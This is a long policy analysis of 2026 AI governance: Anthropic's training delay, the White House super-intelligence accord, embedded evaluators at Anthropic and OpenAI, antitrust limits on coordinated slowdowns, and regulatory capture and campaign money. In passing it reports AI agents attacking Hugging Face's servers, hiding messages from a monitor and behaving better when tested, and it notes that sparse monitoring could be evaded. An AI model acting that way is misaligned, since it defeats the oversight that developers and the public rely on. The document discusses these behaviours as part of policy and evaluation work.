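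Anthropic's six-week delay comes closest to that case. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted it, and that he would extend it if safety progress did not satisfy him by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, so the 5 per cent in the Bulgarian report was probably based on an earlier price. But Anthropic had already raised $81 billion by selling shares eleven days before, and announcing the delay before that sale would have put much more money at risk.

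An outsider could confirm the postponement only by seeing what the company's computers are doing. The METR staff inside Anthropic are the outsiders best placed to do this, if their access extends that far.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after news of the shelved release, six executives went to the White House and signed a one-page agreement with Trump. They were Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company accepts four layers of control:

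1. Technical controls monitor models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, during training as well as deployment, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

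The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law. For now the accord creates no new legal duties, Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own.

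The third layer was not part of the 2023 commitments, which included testing by outsiders but no audit of a company's own controls. Its weakness is that the auditor judges only whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A monitoring program designed to read one in every thousand messages from a company's agents would meet this standard if it did so, even though a swarm of agents could plan an attack in the other 999. King and Lenox found the same gap in Responsible Care.

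The accord also contains no capability threshold or condition under which a company must stop. A developer could satisfy all four layers while training new models as fast as it can. This helps explain why Zuckerberg and Amodei could both sign it. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier, and it includes outside evaluators, which were Amodei's first step.

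Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in evaluators, and both cite the accord. Meta was using outside evaluators in several areas before it signed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's promise of 12 September. He thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly meets the accord but clearly falls short of the promise. If so, the accord has given OpenAI a lower standard to measure itself against.

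### What embedded evaluators can see

Most outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage while its developer is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testers cannot learn about those procedures from the model alone. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

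ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed "ongoing, employee-like access", and that Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

#### Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

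The other evaluators have less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

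Business ties complicate the choice of evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly, but the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose prospective owner, Nvidia, sells chips to the developers that Hugging Face would assess.

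METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the labs give it free use of their models, and it depends on their goodwill for that access. An accountant who is dismissed by one client can audit others, but only a handful of companies have frontier models for METR to examine.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

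- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It has six people inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring as well.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site finding out how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
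- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

The assessors see material that outsiders seldom do, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining. But the assessors have access only to what their assignments cover, while an employee can usually pursue any suspicion. Apollo's assignment is limited to particular claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though not merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

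Contact with staff is the most disputed restriction. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and must be involved before Apollo's team has a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She says employees "help you find your blind spots".

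Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to meet a deadline. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its inspection essential to the pilot. This right protects readers from mistaking a partial inspection for a complete one. But an engineer who is not on the approved list, and knows that OpenAI will hear she approached Apollo, may never do so.

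OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Giving four organisations complete access at once would also have been unwise, since a thief who compromised any one of them could reach the company's secrets. Tomek Korbak is not persuaded. He was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and is one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to withdraw quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms confirm his main complaint, that the assessors are there to do specific jobs.

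#### What deep access has already found

METR's two November reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can learn with enough access. METR interviewed staff and had about 11 weeks of internal data and a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. The reviews grew out of an arrangement that predates the embedded programme.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording fits 1.97, but it would also fit a much less alarming figure such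 as 1.2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference matters because Anthropic's policy contains an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic said they had not, and without METR's review the public would have had only the company's assessment.

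The public still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this makes the work harder to check. He defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right about the roadmap, since Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A government agency could read the evidence without publishing it, but no agency currently has the right to demand it from Anthropic.

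In mid-November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over the internal messages that its embedded assessors are not allowed to read.

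## Whether competition law lets rivals agree to slow down

Competition law generally lets a company pause its own training, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did in 2026, but it may not let rivals agree to pause together. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down on its own.

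To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. They point to the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave to Amodei's essay, and to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a deal, and companies that separately become more careful after the same accident have not conspired. A message in which two labs agreed on a date for slowing down would be much stronger evidence.

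### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most contracts, since a baker who promises Monday's loaves to one café can't sell them to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints, which judges identify in two ways.

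Some agreements among rivals, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, almost always do harm, so judges condemn them outright, or "per se". If two cement makers agree to produce a tenth less each, they lose in court even if they had a good reason. Judges weigh most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also benefits competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

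A lab that misjudges the law could owe private plaintiffs three times their loss. If an illegal slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, the labs could owe $600 million. Executives can also go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for blatant cartels.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement to cut output. Much would depend on its terms. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look far worse than a plan to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable. The labs could argue that courts condemn outright only familiar kinds of agreement, and that an AI slowdown is new. If the court accepted that argument, it would weigh the agreement's effects and could still rule against the labs.

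### Why safety may be no defence

AI companies that agreed to slow down could lose in court because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the people who used their buildings and bridges.

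The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the rule of reason does not allow a "defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition serves the public, in quality and safety as well as price, so an industry that believes it is an exception has to persuade Congress.

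Amodei makes a similar case for pacing, arguing that competition makes developers rush and that rushing is dangerous. A lab that defended an agreement this way would be telling the court that the agreement's purpose was to reduce competition.

The labs would do better to show that an agreement helps their customers. Suppose many businesses won't buy AI agents because they can't tell which ones are safe. A shared safety test would let them compare products, and developers would then compete harder on safety. A court can count that as a benefit to competition, but it may not be able to count the protection of people who never buy the product, such as the owners of the servers that OpenAI's agents attacked. Harm to outsiders would therefore probably be a weak argument in an antitrust case, although it is one of Amodei's best arguments for a statute.

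Specialists disagree about how far the 1978 ruling goes. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether rivals who coordinate on safety need special protection. One replied that the ruling arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. Several others thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. The two views are compatible if "legitimate cooperation" means joint research or testing, which need not restrict competition much.

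### From shared research to a ceiling on capability

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats exchanging technical safety information as legally safe, and coordinating release dates, capabilities and the pace of innovation as much closer to violating competition law. On that basis, the main proposals rank roughly as follows by legal risk, although no court has ruled on any of them.

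| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Low | Exchanging costs, product plans or launch dates as well |
| A joint evaluator | Low to moderate | Letting the evaluator pass one lab's plans to another |
| Common testing standards | Moderate | Writing a test that newcomers can't pass, or jointly shutting out those who fail |
| Agreed release delays | High | Fixing a delay that no joint test requires |
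| An agreed ceiling on capability | Highest | Adding penalties for a lab that exceeds it |

Sharing research carries the least antitrust risk because it need not limit what anyone sells. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the antitrust laws, said companies could normally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, one lab could tell another how its agents had hidden messages from a monitor. The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act also requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government risk paying only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, rather than triple damages. The Mercatus Center explains that companies can't usually capture the full benefit of basic discoveries, which gives society a reason to favour joint research.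 But the Act generally does not protect a promise to do less research of one's own, so it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

A joint evaluator is fairly safe under competition law if it reports only whether each lab follows its own safety rules. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI under separate arrangements, which do not by themselves amount to an agreement between the two labs. If METR told one lab how far ahead the other was, the labs could use that information to coordinate their launches.

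Testing standards can exclude competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to this campaign. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from July 2026, warns of a similar danger in AI, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes.

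An agreement to delay releases restricts sales directly. Labs could defend one most easily if the delay were a necessary part of a lawful joint project. If a joint test took 30 days, a promise not to release a model before the results came in might be reasonable. A six-month wait not tied to a test would look more like an agreement to cut output.

A ceiling on capability, such as the perplexity limit that Pachocki wants developers to agree on, would stop rivals from making a better product. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the same year. AI developers would be in a very different moral position from the carmakers, because they would be holding back a technology that they think endangers the public rather than one that protects it. A court that followed the 1978 ruling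 strictly might refuse to consider that difference.

### European law

A slowdown that affected European customers would also have to comply with EU competition law. *AI & antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen ways in which AI developers might cooperate and concluded that several could infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

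Article 101 exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains. A joint test could meet these conditions more easily than a ceiling. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that the Commission can also act against concerted practices and exchanges of information, so the labs could not escape the article just by avoiding a formal contract. No Commission statement on AI pacing had been reported by early December.

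### Three lawful routes

The quickest route is an advance opinion from the Justice Department, called a business review letter. The labs would describe their proposal in detail, and the department would say whether it currently intended to sue. The process can be fast. In March 2020 the department promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days. The department could still change its mind, and the letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, though a judge might find it persuasive.

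A statutory exemption would bind all of them, but Congress would have to specify which companies could agree on what, and for how long. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already protects some government-sponsored agreements for national defence. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. But Congress wrote that law mainly to help industry supply what the country needs in an emergency, so using it to slow an industry down would invite a legal challenge.

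The labs would not need an agreement if the government mandated a slowdown. If a federal law required every developer to wait 60 days, each would be obeying the law separately. Amodei's November principles would work this way. The bill Anthropic drafted in October would do much less to set a common pace. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model, and could seek one only over a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Rivals may campaign together for a mandate, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint appeals to the government, even for laws that would reduce competition.

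The president's approval does not exempt an agreement between rivals from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it, but the court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised. The signatories of the White House Accord should therefore be careful what they discuss at their regular meetings.

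### What officials have said since September

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Woodward offered to meet any lab with a concern, but said that none had asked for a meeting.

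By 7 October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the wider guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and that the agencies asked for comments on replacements in February 2026 but had issued none by July.

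*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* noted that other lawmakers doubted the largest companies should get such help. By early December, there was no news that an exemption had become law.

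The labs have disagreed about whether they need a waiver from competition law. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for weeks and needed no waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Lehane is probably right about conversations on technical safety, but his answer does not cover an agreement on pace, which Amodei also wants.

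### Whether an exemption would shelter a cartel

Members of a price cartel are like the firms in the two-firm game, since they all earn more if they all hold back. If the labs jointly postponed their next models by six months, each could keep selling its current model without fear of a better one and spend less on competing. Nobody could tell from their profits whether they had agreed for the sake of safety.

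*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that safety talks can go ahead without it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, which gives him an interest in the matter, but also means a cartel might harm his company. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, thinks an exemption is unnecessary because the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety.

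Lawyers who advise the labs suggest safeguards. Mondaq recommends that companies define their cooperation narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information, consider whom the cooperation might exclude, and keep making their own decisions. The last recommendation is a serious problem for pacing, because if each lab remains free to decide when to train and release its models, none can rely on the others to wait. An agreement that solved the problem in the two-firm game would have to take away some of that freedom, which would make it legally dangerous.

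Congress could let rival labs agree to slow down, but set conditions. It could require federal officials to attend the meetings and membership to be open to every frontier developer, ban discussion of prices, and make the antitrust exemption expire after a year or two. An outside evaluator could handle the labs' secrets. These conditions would make a cartel harder to hide, but officials would still have to judge whether each delay was longer than safety required.

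Updated guidance or a favourable business review letter would probably give the labs enough confidence to share research, testing and evaluators. Neither would settle whether they can legally agree to delays or a ceiling on capability, because subscribers could still sue. Dismissal of the California case might not settle this either, if the judge found only that the companies had never made an agreement. Settling it would take an act of Congress that either exempted a defined agreement from the Sherman Act or ordered every developer to slow down. Only an order would bind Meta, because Zuckerberg could stay out of an exempted agreement.

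## Whether executives' calls for rules serve their own companies

A law that slowed every developer down would cost Anthropic and OpenAI money, but they could still gain overall if it cost their rivals more. Suppose that audits, reports and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 50 per cent for a start-up with $40 million, which would probably close. If the large company keeps a quarter of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would recover its $20 million by gaining $80 million in sales, the combined revenue of two such start-ups.

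In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Zuckerberg said Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, but "that just might be harder for a smaller company getting started", according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

Companies also have more reason than the public to work on the details of a rule. If a rule costs 100 million people $2 each and brings five companies $40 million each, few of those people will write to Congress, but every company will hire lobbyists. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because regulators know less than the companies do, the technology changes quickly, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

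### How thresholds change the result

Anthropic's June framework would exempt the start-up in this example, which is far below its thresholds for revenue ($500 million) and research spending. The heaviest burden would fall on companies just above the thresholds. A developer with $510 million in revenue would spend about 4 per cent of it on compliance, roughly forty times the giant's share. It might prefer to stay below the revenue threshold, because if it keeps a quarter of its extra sales as profit, it would need about $580 million in revenue to be better off than it was at just under $500 million.

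A threshold based on computing power alone protects small companies less reliably. If a chip performs 500 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million. The $40 million start-up could afford that, but compliance would then cost it nearly twice as much as the computing. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $111 million, more than the start-up can afford now, though chips keep getting cheaper.

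Exempting small companies is also risky, because a small company can build a dangerous model. A revenue threshold would not cover a developer that earned nothing and gave its model away.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why people with very different motives often back the same rule. Some American states used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups could help the ban pass without ever meeting, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it and the bootleggers had profits to share with the politicians.

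The bootleggers' support did not make the Baptists insincere, but it depended on the form of the rule. The bootleggers benefited from a ban on selling alcohol, but an enforced ban on drinking it would have ruined them. With AI, too, the details of a rule matter more than the general demand for regulation, and a detail that keeps rivals out without making anyone safer is a reason for suspicion.

Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a newsletter article hostile to the labs, cites the American meat industry as a precedent. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to their meat. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they fought mainly over who would pay for it, and the Treasury kept paying. Their smaller competitors also had to meet the federal requirements. But consumers benefited from the inspections too, so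 the example supports the view that rules serve the public as much as the view that they serve the companies calling for them.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023, describing the heads of AI companies as bootleggers who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source software. He invests in such start-ups himself. One person can also be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei, for example, may believe his warnings and still profit from the rules he proposes.

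### Sacks's charge and the replies

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti, who edits technology coverage at Semafor, thought Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". According to Freedom Bunker, Sacks had said in May 2025 that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic exaggerated it to get headlines.

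In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks wrote of Amodei's November plan, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now use. But Amodei's principles apply only to frontier companies, so an insurer that adapted a small model to sort its claims would have no obligations under them. Sacks's objection would be strong against a law that covered every model, and he would be right to worry if Congress later lowered the thresholds or made the company that trained the original model answerable for every customer's version.

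Amodei had answered the general charge in October 2025, after the attack on Clark. He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense, and that the company had supported exempting small developers from California's SB 53. His first point applies to start-ups that build on Claude, but not to those that train competing models, whose failure might benefit Anthropic.

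Sacks also proposed a test on 13 September, telling the labs to slow down without demanding rules in return. If they didn't, he wrote in a post printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies have since paused some training without waiting for Congress. Sacks nonetheless repeated the charge in November, without saying how long a pause would satisfy him. He could argue that the pauses were short and that both companies still want rules.

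#### Developers of open models

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and change them. The developer then can't recall the model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. A law that required developers to be able to do any of these things for models above a certain level of capability would in effect ban publishing those models' weights, so these companies risk more from regulation than the cost of audits.

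That would help the companies that keep their models closed. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some investors doubt Anthropic can withstand cheaper open tools. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote in a post quoted by Huang and Isaac that nobody would solve AI safety "behind the closed doors of a handful of frontier labs".

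Nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can alter, which is why safety advocates fear open models and the developers of those models fear the law. So a limit on publishing the most capable weights has supporters who are worried about safety as well as supporters who would profit from it. A fair way to judge such a limit would be to see whether it started at a level where tests had shown a serious danger, or just above the models that Anthropic and OpenAI already sell.

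#### Who inspects the inspectors

Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent of the labs. Sacks called the evaluator METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley wants the labs to have no say over the evaluators or the rules.

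METR's conduct so far does not suggest that it protects Anthropic. In November it found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the speed-up from AI, which was embarrassing for a company that had just sold shares. Still, a public agency could remove most of the suspicion by choosing the evaluators itself.

### What the companies lobbied for

Sacks's theory predicts that large labs will press for strict rules, but their record on actual bills is mixed. By the time Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI had already worked to soften the European Union's AI Act. According to documents that Time magazine published in June 2023, the company told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The table also covers SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

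| Company | Public position | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing in 2023, mandatory national rules in 2026 | Lobbied in 2022 for lighter duties on general-purpose models, then signed the code of practice in 2025 | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead | Asked for it in 2025 and 2026 |
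| Anthropic | Transparency laws until 2026, then testing and power to block models | Signed the code | Sought changes, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed before it passed | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws in 2025, drafted a bill overriding them in 2026, then asked for a floor |
| Google | Hassabis wants a standards body | Lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that use models, then signed the code with reservations | Opposed | Trade groups to which it belongs opposed it | Asked for it in 2025 |
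| Meta | Each company responsible for its own safety | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it became law | Lobbied for the ten-year freeze, according to the Financial Times |

The voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, so refusing to sign it did not free Meta from the law.

OpenAI's position on SB 1047 was that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. That is a reasonable view, but Congress had passed no frontier safety law, so defeating the Californian bill left developers with no such rule. By September 2026 the company's position had shifted somewhat. According to Malone News, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, endorsed four pending Californian bills as well as a national law.

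Anthropic's 2024 letters on SB 1047 do not fit the capture theory well. The company asked legislators to drop the state's power to act before a model had caused any harm, but in 2026 Amodei asked for that kind of power. A company that had wanted rules to keep out newcomers would have welcomed the stricter version of the bill. Amodei's explanation, that the risks have become clearer and more urgent, fits better. However, Anthropic has asked for different things within a couple of months on federal preemption of state laws, and preemption would have served its interests.

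### Capture as too little regulation

Sacks worries that the labs will get rules that suit them, but many researchers are more concerned that the labs will face hardly any rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture might look like in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

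The experts most often named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, as the industry's method. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example of influence over research. It found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent paper on AI policy had commercial ties to the industry that the paper did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta.

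Interviews with 17 people can show how capture might work, but not how often it happens. The study does suggest that Sacks considers only one kind of capture. If an executive persuades legislators to spend a year on extinction and ignore discrimination by lending software, his company may benefit even if nobody enacts the rule he proposed. It may also benefit if he persuades them that any rule would give China the lead.

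### The money in the 2026 elections

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation and a single national law. Its main committee reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026) that it received $25.2 million between January and March, spent or passed on $13.4 million, and had $51.1 million left. Nearly all the money it had raised by then came from four people. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC filings, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman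 and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

Public First, a rival network, backs candidates who want more oversight. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic made its gifts on condition that the group not spend them on elections. Even with that condition, Anthropic's money can help the group's campaigns, because using it to pay staff leaves more of other donors' money to spend on them.

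| Network | Main funders | What it wants | Reported money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | One national law and lighter rules | $80.8 million raised and $37.3 million spent on campaigns by autumn |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stricter oversight | $80 million raised by its non-profit arm |
| Meta's committees | Meta | Influence over state elections | $65 million announced |

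The spending total for Leading the Future comes from the tracker Citation Needed, and the figure for Meta comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Published totals differ because some cover only money that committees have reported, while others include promised money. Leading the Future claimed in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One of those affiliates is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

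Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill, ran for Congress as a Democrat and lost in June. The attack on him may have been a warning to other legislators, though Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

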